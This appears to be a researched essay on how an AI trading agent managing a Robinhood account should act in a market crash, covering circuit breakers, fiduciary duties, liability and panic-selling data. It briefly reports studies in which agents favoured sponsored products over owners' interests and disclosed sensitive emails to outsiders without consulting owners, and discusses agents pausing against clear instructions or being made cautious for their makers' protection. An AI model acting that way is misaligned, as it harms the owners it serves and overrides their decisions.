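# How an AI agent managing someone's money should behave during a market panic

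## AI agents with trading authority, and what happens in a fast crash

An AI trading agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that can buy and sell investments in a person's brokerage account. The owner writes instructions in ordinary language, and the agent places the orders. In the autumn of 2026 Robinhood, an American broker with tens of millions of customers, began adding such agents to its phone app. Some of these agents will be running the next time share prices collapse. An agent could then carry out its instructions, stop trading, or ask the owner, and it is not obvious which it should do.

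Suppose an owner has 1,000 shares, worth $100 each, in a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Some months ago the owner gave an agent standing instructions. The money is for retirement in about twenty years. The agent may not borrow or trade options, and it must sell half of the shares if the account loses more than 5% in a single day. The agent checks the account every hour. At 11 one morning the fund is down 3%. At noon it is down 7% and the account is worth $93,000, so the instruction to sell applies. The owner is in a meeting until two with a silenced phone.

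### What agents can do in real accounts

Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents in May 2026, at first for customers who could connect their own program. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced a version for everyone else that runs inside the app, and it was live by the company's earnings call in late October. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described a demonstration in which the user named the agent, chose a model (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8) and typed instructions in plain English. An instruction can be as simple as an order for $200 of Ford shares. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page for people who connect an outside agent, gives more ambitious examples. One is to keep a portfolio at a fixed split between two shares. Another is to buy $100 of a share every time its price drops 2% or more in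 a day. An agent with that instruction would be buying on the day of the opening case.

The agent can trade only with the money in a separate account, although an outside agent can also read the balances and order history of the owner's other Robinhood accounts. The owner can cap how much the agent trades at a time. By default, a trade approvals setting makes the agent show the owner each order before placing it, but the owner can turn this off. When Robinhood first gave agents access, FX News Group's *Robinhood launches Agentic Trading and Agentic Credit Card* described a notification for every trade and a button that disconnects the agent.

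The opening case assumes that the owner switched approvals off, which anyone who wants an agent to act during a meeting has to do. With approvals on, the sale would wait until two o'clock.

Recurring tasks, which Robinhood calls Loops, would make this sort of absence routine. An owner could have the agent check the market every morning and trade under set conditions, or run a strategy overnight. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still lists Loops as coming soon. It also warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* gives some idea of the details, though it was written for employees who tested the agent before release, and the terms for customers may differ. It allowed an automated task to run as often as once a minute. Switching the agent off stopped new orders but did not cancel those it had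 already submitted. A notice counted as received once Robinhood had sent it, whether or not the owner had read it.

Not much money is at stake so far. More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents by late September, or about one in 190 of the 28.5 million customers with funded accounts reported in IT Finanzmagazin's *Agentic Trading* (2026). A month later these accounts held over $250 million, according to a Chinese financial site's record of the earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 an account, or less if the number of accounts had grown by then. The owner with $100,000 is well above the average, though Robinhood said on the same call that use was accelerating. Robinhood also reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses may not be trades, because the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading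 with your agent* include looking up a price, checking whether a share can be traded and simulating an order, as well as placing and cancelling one. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, let customers connect outside agents, but as of September Roberts knew of no other broker offering agents to non-technical customers on this scale.

### How an agent differs from a robo-adviser and a chatbot

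Automatic management of private portfolios is older than language models. A rule-based robo-adviser asks a new client about age, goals and tolerance for loss, assigns a mix of funds, and restores that mix by formula when prices pull it out of shape. Anyone who knows the formula can work out in advance what it will do on a day when shares fall 7%. (Typically it does nothing, or it buys some shares, because they have shrunk below their allotted portion.)

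An agent's conduct is harder to predict, because a language model has to interpret the owner's instructions as events unfold. For example, Robinhood's sample instruction about buying after a 2% drop leaves unclear whether a 7% fall in one day is one occasion to buy or three. A programmer would have to settle that before the rule could run, but a model may interpret it differently on different days. This flexibility is also useful, because an agent can take account of a goal that isn't in any formula, such as retirement in twenty years.

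A chatbot that only advises is as flexible as an agent but has no access to the account. In *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), the law firm Debevoise reserves the word "agentic" for AI that completes more than one task without human involvement. It also describes a journalist who asked ChatGPT to design a "clever and highly aggressive" portfolio, which gained 10% in two weeks. People who use a chatbot for ideas still have to place the order themselves, and may change their minds before they do. An agent with approvals switched off removes that step. Robinhood nonetheless classes the agent's account as self-directed, holds the owner responsible for every trade, and says that hosting an agent is not financial advice.

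### Orders, liquidity and trading halts

The result of a decision to sell depends on the type of order. A market order sells at once, at whatever price buyers are offering. A limit order sells only at a stated price or better. With a limit of $93, the owner in the opening case gets at least $93 a share or doesn't sell. A stop order stays inactive until the price falls to a set level, then becomes a market order. If the price is dropping quickly, an owner with a stop at $95 may receive only $93, because that may be the most any remaining buyer is offering by the time the order goes through.

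The instruction to sell half after a 5% loss resembles a stop order at $95, but a stop order executes automatically, while the instruction depends on an agent that checks once an hour and could decide not to sell.

How far the price slips depends on liquidity, which is how much can be sold without moving the price much. Suppose the agent sends a market order to sell 500 shares when the price is $93. On a calm day, buyers want many thousands of shares within a cent or two of that price, so the sale brings in about $46,500. In a crash, many buyers withdraw. If the remaining buyers want 100 shares at $93, 200 at $92 and 200 at $90, the same order brings in $45,700. These figures are invented. They overstate the likely slip for a large index fund, where one private owner's order barely moves the price, but they are more realistic for a small company's shares or when thousands of other accounts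 are selling in the same minute.

American exchanges stop trading when prices fall far enough. The market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, depend on how far the S&P 500 has dropped since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. | Price of the fund in the opening case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt | $93 |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt | $87 |
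| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day | $80 |

The market in the opening case has just reached the first threshold, and nothing can trade until about a quarter past twelve. During those fifteen minutes, the agent can prepare an order or send a message, but it cannot sell. Placing an order during the halt is still risky. The broker E*TRADE warns that a limit order placed then may go unfilled, and that a market order may fill far from the expected price.

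Individual shares have a separate mechanism, the limit up/limit down (LULD) plan. It sets a band around the share's average price over the preceding five minutes and blocks trades outside it. The LULD Operating Committee, which runs the plan, gives the current widths in its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for companies in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 (an index of about a thousand large companies) and for the more heavily traded funds. It is 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the band for the large companies and funds doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. The fund in the opening case, with an average price of $93, could trade between $88.35 and $97.65. If the lowest price any seller is asking drops to the bottom of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, which the exchange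 can extend by another five.

The committee counted 10,763 of these five-minute halts in 2025, about 43 per trading day and 22.5% more than in 2024. Roughly 65% of them involved shares priced at $3 or more in companies outside the two indexes, so people who own shares in large companies encounter them less often. The bands have two gaps that matter for agents. Because the average moves with the price, a share can fall 7% over a couple of hours without touching its band. The bands also apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Robinhood already lets customers trade hundreds of shares and funds through the night on weekdays, and advertises agents that will look for opportunities while the owner sleeps. The committee is working on bands for overnight trading, but they are not yet in place.

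### What counts as a fast crash

A fast crash is a market-wide fall over minutes to days, too quick for the usual portfolio review. Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* gives two standard examples. In October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost almost 23% in one day, which led to the first circuit breakers. On 9 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% within minutes of the opening.

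A long decline gives the owner more time to reconsider than a fast crash does, even when the total loss is larger. The S&P 500 lost more than half its value between October 2007 and March 2009, but over those seventeen months an agent would have had many chances to raise the matter at regular reviews. In a fast crash, the agent may have to decide whether to act before the owner knows that anything has happened.

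A fall in one share because of real news calls for a different response. If a drug company loses 40% in a morning because its only product failed a trial, the company is worth less, and there is no particular reason to expect the price to recover. Selling at the new price may be sensible. An agent can easily check whether other shares have fallen too, since a single call to Robinhood's price tool covers up to 20 of them.

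Telling a fast crash from the start of a long decline is much harder, and may be impossible on the day. The trading halt on 9 March 2020 could have marked the worst of the fall, but a second halt followed that Thursday.

### Follow, pause or ask

In the opening case, the agent can follow the instruction and sell 500 shares when trading resumes. It can also pause, placing no new orders for a time, or ask the owner by message and wait for the answer. Suppose the fund reopens at $92, then either recovers to $95 by two o'clock and closes at $98, or falls to $90 by two and closes at $88.

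| Agent's choice at noon | Account at the close if prices recover | Account at the close if prices keep falling |
|---|---|---|
| Follow: sell half at $92 | $95,000 | $90,000 |
| Pause for the rest of the day | $98,000 | $88,000 |
| Ask: the owner confirms the sale at two | $96,500 | $89,000 |

The agent cannot know at noon which column describes its situation, so the closing balance is a poor test of its conduct. Each choice can also be a mistake given what the agent does know at the time.

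Following the 5% rule is wrong if the owner wrote it for an ordinary bad day and never pictured a halted market with few buyers. The owner also wrote in the instructions what the money is for, and selling at $92 does little for a retirement twenty years away. But the owner may have written the rule for exactly this day, knowing that a larger loss would be unbearable. In that case, an agent that pauses replaces a clear order with its own judgement, and in the second afternoon that costs the owner $2,000. A pause can also fail if the agent sent the sell order at 12:01 and paused at 12:05, because the order still stands unless the agent cancels it.

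Asking the owner is safe only if the owner can answer. Here the agent sends its message at noon, but the owner's phone is silenced. For the next two hours, asking has the same effect as pausing, except that the agent has not decided to pause and may have no plan for what to do if the fund drops another 6% before the reply. The owner may also have written the rule to avoid facing this decision in the middle of a crash, since someone who wanted to be asked could have left trade approvals on.

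## What the law and professional codes require of someone who manages another's money

Under American law, a human manager who accepts an owner's instructions owes the owner care, loyalty and obedience. On most days a single trade can satisfy all three duties. In a crash they can conflict, because a clear order to sell half the shares may be bad for an owner who won't need the money for twenty years.

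### Care, loyalty and obedience

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, gives the fullest official account of care and loyalty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). The interpretation covers people and firms paid to give investment advice. An adviser must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends", where the principal is the client.

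The duty of care requires an adviser to have a reasonable belief that its advice is in the client's best interest, to seek the best terms when it arranges trades, and to monitor the account as often as the agreed service requires. To form that belief for a private client, the adviser must first ask about the client's finances, experience, financial sophistication and goals. An agent in a brokerage account may not have asked about any of these. In the opening case, the agent knows the owner's time horizon and the 5% limit, but not whether the $100,000 was all of the owner's savings or a tenth of them.

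Even if the agent follows the instruction to sell, its duty of care affects how it sells. The SEC describes the aim as maximising value for the client under the circumstances at the time of the trade. A limit order at $91 would protect the owner from a very low price after the halt, but if the fund reopens at $90, nothing sells and the agent has not carried out the instruction.

The agent checks the account once an hour, so it missed the moment the loss passed 5%. An agent that checked every minute might have sold near $95 instead of $92, a difference of $1,500 on 500 shares. Under the SEC's interpretation, an adviser and client may agree on any monitoring frequency, with or without extra checks when markets move, if the adviser fully discloses the arrangement and the client gives informed consent. A careful manager would therefore have explained the drawback of hourly checks when the owner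 wrote the rule.

The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to consent, and disclosure does not excuse advice that is bad for the client. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) points to a conflict at Robinhood, which relies on payments from trading firms for sending them its customers' orders, known as payment for order flow. The broker could receive two payments if a customer sells today and buys back next week, but none if the customer waits. A loyal agent would ignore that income when deciding whether to trade. It also could not hold back a sale just to spare other investors a further fall, because it owes its loyalty to the owner of the money.

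The duty to obey comes from the law of agency, in which an "agent" is a person, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, who acts for someone else, the "principal". The standard summary of that law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which isn't a statute but which courts rely on heavily. Section 8.09, which appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), requires a human agent to stay within the authority the principal has given and to comply with all of the principal's lawful instructions. It has no exception for instructions the agent considers unwise.

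The CFP Board, which certifies financial planners in the United States, lists following the client's instructions as a duty alongside care and loyalty. Planners must comply with all "reasonable and lawful directions" from a client. On one common reading, "reasonable" refers to the client's ability to decide, which dementia or pressure from a relative might impair, and not to the quality of the decision. On that reading, a planner could not refuse an order just because the client gave it in a panic.

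### Reading an instruction as the owner meant it

A human agent has to work out what an instruction means before obeying it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a legal textbook, reprints the test in section 2.02 of the Restatement. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's fiduciary duty. The test applies when the agent decides how to act, so anything the agent has learned since the principal gave the instruction also counts.

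An agent also has authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to the task. In the textbook's example, someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but may not sell the agent's home to pay for the trip. By the same reasoning, an agent told to sell half of the fund could cancel its own unfilled order to buy more of it, but it could not treat a continuing fall in prices as authority to sell the other half.

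The 5% rule is most naturally read literally. The owner wrote the retirement goal and the loss limit in the same set of instructions, and so presumably had the twenty-year horizon in mind when setting the limit. The agent would have grounds for a narrower reading if, for example, the account had held shares in a single company and the owner had explained when writing the rule that it was there in case that company collapsed. The agent would then know that the owner had not meant a fall in the whole market. A vaguer instruction, such as "get me out if things look bad," would also leave more room for interpretation, and the agent should interpret it partly in light of its fiduciary duty.

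Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, a human agent's authority ends altogether once circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. A crash that takes 7% off the account is hardly such a circumstance if the agent is following a rule written for days when the account loses more than 5%. A faulty price feed is a better example, because if it showed the fund at $93 while the fund was really trading at $99, the owner would not want the sale, whatever the rule said.

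### Where care and obedience conflict

Human advisers usually reconcile the duties of care and obedience by telling a client when they think a sale is a mistake, then placing the order if the client still wants it. In the opening case, the owner is out of reach, so nobody can advise them at noon. A careful adviser would have asked some months earlier whether the owner wanted to sell even when the entire market had fallen, and even right after a trading halt. By noon, the adviser can do little more to meet the duty of care than choose the right type of order and use the fifteen-minute halt to try to reach the owner.

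How much room the adviser has for judgement depends on the agreement. The SEC contrasts managing a private client's portfolio under few restrictions with managing a bond fund within written limits on concentration, credit quality and maturity. The owner's instructions resemble both cases. They leave the agent almost no discretion over the 500 shares that the rule covers, but they leave open what to do with the other 500, so the agent has to rely on the goal of retirement in twenty years.

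Under these texts, a human manager who could not reach the owner would probably have to sell when trading resumed. To justify pausing, the manager would need a reason based on what the owner meant, not just a general belief that selling in a crash is unwise.

The position would be different if the owner had agreed to pauses beforehand. In February 2017 the SEC's staff issued guidance suggesting that robo-advisers disclose when they might override their algorithm, for example by halting trading in a stressed market. An owner who signs up knowing about such pauses has accepted them as part of the service, which isn't true of a pause the agent improvises, even if the effect on the account is the same.

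### Judging the decision by what was known at noon

Trust law has an explicit rule against hindsight. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 is a model law for trustees, who manage property for others, and most American states have adopted it. Under section 8, a trustee's prudence must be judged by the facts and circumstances at the time of the decision. The Act does not govern an owner trading with their own money, but its rule suits the opening case well, because the $3,000 a pause might gain and the $2,000 it might lose both depend on prices after noon.

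Florida applies a similar principle to people who act under a power of attorney. Under the statute published by the Florida Senate, someone who has breached no duty is not liable if the property loses value. Conversely, a manager who ignores a valid instruction to sell has breached a duty even if the price then rises, although the owner has no loss to recover.

The 1994 Act also changed what courts examine when they judge prudence. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* recounts that courts once assessed each investment separately, following an 1830 Massachusetts decision that stressed the safety of capital. Under the Act, they consider the whole portfolio and the purposes of the trust. A 7% fall in one fund is therefore weak evidence by itself about whether holding it is prudent. If the fund is a tenth of the owner's savings and the rest is in cash, selling half the holding protects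 very little.

Palkowski argues that the Act would allow a trustee to delegate investing to an AI system. The trustee would have to choose the system carefully, define what it may do, and review its conduct periodically. If the owner in the opening case were a trustee for a child, spending two hours in a meeting would hardly count as neglect, but never having checked how the agent behaves when markets fall sharply might.

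### Advisers, brokers and accounts that nobody has to watch

The law imposes these duties only on people in certain roles. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, describes a system of "categories and consequences" in which anyone the law classes as another person's agent owes that person a duty of loyalty. In finance, the important categories are adviser and broker.

An adviser is a fiduciary throughout the relationship. A broker mainly carries out customers' orders, but must meet a separate best-interest standard when recommending a trade or strategy to a private customer. That standard doesn't cover trades that customers choose without a recommendation. According to the legal scholar Arthur Laby, whom the SEC quotes, an adviser who has agreed to supervise an account continuously must do so even when no trading occurs, while a broker has no duty to monitor an account over which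 it has no discretion.

| Arrangement | Main duty to the owner | Must the firm watch the account in a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser or robo-adviser managing the account continuously | Care and loyalty throughout | Yes, as often as agreed |
| Broker that recommends a trade | The owner's best interest when recommending | Only if it agreed to |
| Broker that carries out the owner's own orders | Proper handling of the orders | No |
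| AI agent in a self-directed account, as Robinhood sees it | As for the owner's own orders | No |

Brokers can give advice without registering as advisers if the advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business. As Morgan Lewis' *Deciphering the SEC's Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* notes, the SEC clarified in a 2019 companion document that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account is doing more than incidental advising. The agent in the opening case has considerable discretion over anything its instructions don't cover. The legal difficulty is deciding whether that discretion belongs to the broker that offers the agent, the company that trained the model or the owner who switched it on. If it belongs to the owner, there is no fiduciary.

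### Robinhood's position and the case against it

Roberts reports that Robinhood considers a customer who acts on an agent's suggestions to be in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) adds that, as of July, the company classed connected agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit.

Robinhood's position is persuasive for simple orders. Someone who tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford shares has made the investment decision. The 5% rule is a slightly harder case, but the owner still chose both the trigger and the amount, much as with a stop order. The position is weaker when the owner states a goal, such as saving for retirement, and leaves the agent to decide what to buy and when to sell. Robo-advisers do the same job, and the SEC's interpretation applies to them in full. The comparison with a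 friend also fails once the agent can trade without approval, because a friend with an opinion about Ford cannot place the order.

Describing agents as third-party tools was more accurate in May 2026, when Robinhood's customers had to bring their own, than it is for the version inside the company's app. Robinhood now supplies the agent with market data and, according to Roberts, plans to charge for use of the models at the standard rate per token (the unit of text by which AI companies bill). A broker keeps its exemption from registering as an adviser only if it receives no special compensation for advice, and a regulator might ask whether a fee for using the agent counts as such compensation.

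Marketing could also expose the company to liability. In 2023 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed holding a developer liable for its AI system's bad investment advice if the developer's words and conduct would lead a reasonable user to conclude that the system was meant to give investment advice. Under that standard, a developer that called its product an experimental text generator, unfit for giving investment advice, would have a good defence. Robinhood disclaims advice in its terms, but it also promotes agents that look for opportunities overnight, which a customer could reasonably take as an offer to choose investments.

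On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent thirteen questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside AI agent reduces the broker's obligations, when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether anyone involved must act in the user's best interest. They also asked whether the SEC had studied the risk that agents with similar training would sell together. They urged the agency to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in June 2025.

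Foster and Sherman asked for written answers by 31 July. If they received any, the answers had not settled the question of liability by 29 September, when Roberts still described it as unclear. Atkins had earlier shown little appetite for new restrictions, warning in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that the SEC can suffocate innovation when it is too rigid or too inclined to distrust novelty.

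### Who bears the loss

Suppose the agent misreads the 5% rule and sells all 1,000 shares at $92 when it should have kept 500. If the fund closes at $98, the owner has lost $3,000 on those 500 shares, and the agent has no money to pay damages. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, lists four bodies of law that might assign the loss to somebody else: agency law, product liability, contract and statute.

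Agency law gives the owner little recourse against an AI agent itself, because under the Restatement a computer program cannot be a legal agent. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes the agency law scholar Deborah DeMott making the same point. For a product liability claim, the owner would have to prove that the AI agent was defective, and its maker could reply that the owner's instruction was ambiguous. The owner may also have agreed by contract to bear the risk, as Robinhood's customers do.

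The Advisers Act could override that contract, but only if Robinhood is an adviser. In the SEC's view, even a sophisticated client cannot waive an adviser's fiduciary duty. The agency also sees few if any circumstances in which an adviser could lawfully have a private client sign away claims that the law makes unwaivable. The absence of a human decision-maker would also be a weak defence, because the SEC can establish some breaches of the Act by showing negligence, without proving intent. But the Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients cannot sue for damages under the Act, so the owner's claim for the $3,000 would have to rest on state law or the contract.

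Better Markets expects courts to hold companies responsible for their agents whatever the terms say, perhaps to a standard close to strict liability, where the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. It cites a tribunal's decision against Air Canada, whose chatbot had invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the company, but the tribunal made it pay. That case differs from the owner's because Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's own policy, whereas a trading agent acts on instructions that the customer wrote.

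A discrimination case against the software company Workday goes further towards treating an AI vendor as a legal agent. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* explains that the court let a rejected job applicant's claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its screening system. The court distinguished the system from a spreadsheet because the employers had delegated responsibility to it. The ruling did not decide the case, and the applicant was not a customer of Workday.

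The law is much clearer for firms that accept the role of adviser. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece on the site of a professional body for investment managers, argues that duties of loyalty, prudence and care apply in full even when a machine starts the trade, and that the firm must then justify the design of the system as well as the individual trade. The piece cites Two Sigma, an investment firm that settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher altered its live trading models for nearly four years. The SEC blamed the firm's weak controls over its automated systems. If an agent managed accounts for a registered adviser, the firm would likewise be responsible for the agent's mistakes in a crash. Someone who uses an agent in a self-directed account should assume for now that they will bear any loss themselves.

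### Fiduciary norms as a model for the agent's conduct

An agent could behave as a good fiduciary would even if no court ever held anyone to that standard. Desai and Riedl (2026) take roughly this approach in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and oppose applying it directly to software. They think computer scientists have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and should include both in what they train agents to respect. Feng and colleagues likewise include fiduciary duty among their five principles for AI in financial planning, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on agency law and the economics of delegation.

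The main objection to applying fiduciary duties to AI agents is that people follow these duties partly because they have something to lose. An adviser who ignores a client's instructions may have to pay damages, and can lose a licence and a career. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that liability cannot deter an AI system with no assets, reputation or freedom at stake. They also cite experiments as evidence that current agents fail to carry out the duties. In one study of 23 language models, a majority recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. One agent recognised that it ought to consult its owner before granting an outsider's request, but granted it without doing so. A trading agent that reads the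 news during a crash will similarly see a lot of urgent advice to sell from people who are not its owner.

These are good reasons not to trust an agent just because its instructions tell it to be loyal. They are weaker reasons to choose another standard, since the experiments count as failures only because loyalty and obedience were the right things to expect. Human advisers with licences and reputations also fall short. Feng and colleagues cite a study of Canadian households in which the adviser's own characteristics explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' age, time horizon or risk tolerance did.

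Some of a human adviser's caution in a crash is self-protection. For example, the adviser may delay a sale to get a signed letter in case the client complains later. An agent may have an advantage here because it has no career to protect. It should pause or ask for confirmation only when doing so helps the owner. However, its maker and its broker do have reputations and money at stake, and they could make it cautious for their own protection.

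Of the three duties, obedience, including the Restatement's rule for reading instructions, probably transfers best to an AI agent. Under that rule, the agent looks for what the owner meant, given what the agent knows, and this would be just as useful if nobody could be sued. Loyalty needs an addition because several parties shape an agent's behaviour at once. Cheong and colleagues list among them the company that trains the model, the developer who builds the agent around it and the user. Unlike a human adviser, who knows who the client is, an agent needs a clear statement that the owner's interests come before those of the broker and the model's maker in any decision about the owner's money.

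The duty of care is the hardest to apply to AI agents, because the law measures care against the diligence and competence of others in similar circumstances, and agents have no established profession to serve as the benchmark. If regulators compared agents only with one another, and most agents sold in a panic, panic selling would count as ordinary competence. A human adviser is the better comparison for now, particularly where a company presents its agent as equal to professional tools. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for software, which includes verifying the constraints on an action and keeping logs that investigators can examine later. Those logs would let investigators judge a sale by what the agent knew at the time, as the rule against hindsight requires. The agent's own account of why it sold would be less reliable because, as Cheong and colleagues note,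 such systems cannot inspect their own workings in the way a duty of disclosure assumes.

Software can also make some duties unnecessary. Desai and Riedl point out that agents act through other companies' interfaces, and that these interfaces can block unauthorised actions. If the broker's system rejects every order that would involve a loan, the owner's ban on borrowing holds even if the agent ignores it. This doesn't help with the decision at noon between selling 500 shares and waiting, because the agent has authority to do either.

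Fiduciary law also gives little guidance for cases where many agents face the same decision at once. An adviser owes each client a separate duty, and a human adviser with a few hundred clients can fulfill all of those duties without moving the market. But one AI model may manage tens of thousands of accounts. If it interprets similar instructions the same way at the same moment, it can follow each owner's instructions faithfully and still lower the price they all get by selling for everyone at once.

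## Panic selling by private investors: how common it is and what it costs

Few private investors sell out during a crash. In October 2008, the worst month of that year's financial crisis, about three in every thousand households at one large American broker sold nearly all their risky investments. Some people who sold early were better off for a year or more, and much of the harm from selling came from staying out of the market too long afterwards. An agent that treated every sale in a falling market as panic would therefore misjudge some investors.

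### How often households sell out

The most detailed evidence comes from Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, which appeared in the *Journal of Financial Data Science* the following year. They examined 653,455 accounts belonging to 298,556 households, with monthly balances and every trade from January 2003 to December 2015. A household counted as panic selling if it met two conditions in the same month:

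- The value of its risky investments fell by at least 90%.
- Its net sales (sales minus purchases) came to at least 50% of what those investments were worth a month earlier.

The condition on sales excludes a household that did nothing while its only share collapsed. The condition on value allows a lower sales threshold. A definition based on sales alone would need a much higher one, which would miss some people who sold everything. For example, a household might start with $100,000, lose $25,000 as the market falls, and then sell the remaining $75,000. It has no risky investments left, but it sold only 75% of the starting value, so a threshold of 80% would exclude it.

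The owner in the opening case would not count as a panic seller. Selling 500 shares at $92 raises $46,000, or 46% of the original $100,000, and the other 500 shares stay in the account. But the sale would meet a looser definition the researchers also tried, which requires a 50% fall in the account's value and net sales of 25%. With the looser thresholds, they counted many more panic sales, which still peaked in the same bad months.

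In a typical month, about 0.1% of households sold out. The rate reached 0.31% in October 2008, when 710 of 229,703 active households sold out. It was 0.21% in May 2010, the month of the flash crash, in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Over the thirteen years, 26,852 households (9% of the total) sold out at least once, and four-fifths of them only once. An owner's trading history is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will panic in the next crash.

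Only about one in eight of the 36,374 sales happened in the ten months with the highest rates. Most of what the study classes as panic selling happened when the market was fairly calm, and some of those households were presumably buying a home or paying for a divorce. Elkind and colleagues reserve the term "freaking out" for sales in the ten worst months, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data why anyone sold.

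The sample includes only households that still had an account at the end of 2015, so it probably misses some panic sellers, such as anyone who sold everything in 2008 and closed the account for good. The rate was higher in a study of 2.7 million retirement accounts at the investment company Vanguard, where about 1% of investors sold out of shares at the peak of the turmoil in October 2008, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Seniors More Likely to Drop Stocks, Vanguard Research Shows* (2010).

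Investors may also have become steadier since then. Vanguard (2024) reports that before 2014, American fund investors held the most in shares just before large falls and the least just before strong rallies. Their allocations have been relatively stable since 2014.

### Who sells

To see which groups were most likely to sell out, Elkind and colleagues divided each group's share of the sellers by its share of all investors. A ratio of 2 means that the group was twice as common among sellers as in the whole sample. These are some of the ratios for the ten worst months:

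| Group | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Describe their investment knowledge as excellent | 2.1 |
| Describe their investment experience as excellent | 2.0 |
| Work in real estate | 1.9 |
| Aged 65 to 69 | 1.4 |
| Married | 1.2 |
| Aged 30 to 34 | 0.5 |

The study also lists men among the groups that panic sell more often, but this result is weak. The broker had recorded the sex of fewer than 5% of the investors, and the difference between men and women in the ten worst months was not statistically significant.

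Self-described experts may have high ratios because they are overconfident and lose their nerve when a crash surprises them. Or they may trade more actively, in which case selling everything could be part of a strategy. In the study, households that made many same-day trades or held a lot of options were more likely to sell everything, which gives some support to the second explanation. Either way, an agent should not assume that an owner who claims excellent knowledge will make calm decisions in a crash.

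Selling can be prudent for older investors, because someone who retires next year has less time to recover from a loss. Sellers also tended to be older in early 2026, when a conflict with Iran unsettled markets. Vanguard (2026) found that the median age of clients who sold more shares than they bought was 56, compared with 40 for those who bought more than they sold.

The researchers also trained a neural network to predict panic sales a month ahead from a household's characteristics, its past trading and the state of the market. It identified 69.5% of the households that went on to sell out and correctly ruled out 81.5% of those that did not. Among 100,000 households in a typical month, about 131 sell out. The network would flag 91 of them, along with roughly 18,500 households that would not sell out. Because panic sales are so rare, only about one warning in 200 would be right, so an agent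 could not use a profile like this to conclude that its owner was about to panic.

### When selling paid, and when it didn't

Financial advisers usually tell clients not to sell during a crash. To test that advice, Elkind and colleagues calculated what the investments each household held just before selling would have earned by the time the household returned to the market. They counted the sale as helpful if those investments would have lost money.

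Selling during the financial crisis helped many households. A typical household that sold at the start of the crisis and stayed out of the market for 15 months avoided a further loss of 17%. But a household that stayed out for more than about 34 months missed so much of the recovery that began in March 2009 that it would have done better not to sell. Households that sold after March 2009 were generally worse off for selling, because prices kept rising while they were out of the market.

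These results show that a large sale in a crisis isn't necessarily irrational, but they don't provide a strategy, because nobody could know in 2007 how long prices would fall. According to the paper, selling out protects capital in a sustained decline but harms the typical investor in normal conditions.

When a household returned after a sale, it did so within five months 58.5% of the time. But after 30.9% of all the sales, the household had still not returned by the end of 2015. This may overstate how many stayed out, because a household counted as returning only after it had bought back at least half of what it sold and its portfolio had regained at least half its former value. One that bought back 40% counted as still out. Households that sold in late 2015 also had little time to return. Even so, thousands of households missed some or all of a long rally.

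The crash of 2020 shows how much it matters when sellers buy back in. The S&P 500 peaked on 19 February, and Vanguard's *Cash panickers* (2020) records a fall of 34% by 23 March, then a rise of 36% by the end of May. An investor who had $100,000 in an index fund at the peak and sold everything on 11 March, when the index was down 19.2%, would have had $80,800 in cash. Someone who held on would have had $66,000 at the low and about $89,800 at the end of May. The table excludes dividends, interest and tax.

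| Date the investor buys back | Balance at the end of May | Compared with never selling |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March, at the low | $109,900 | $20,100 more |
| 16 April | $87,400 | $2,400 less |
| 31 May | $80,800 | $9,000 less |

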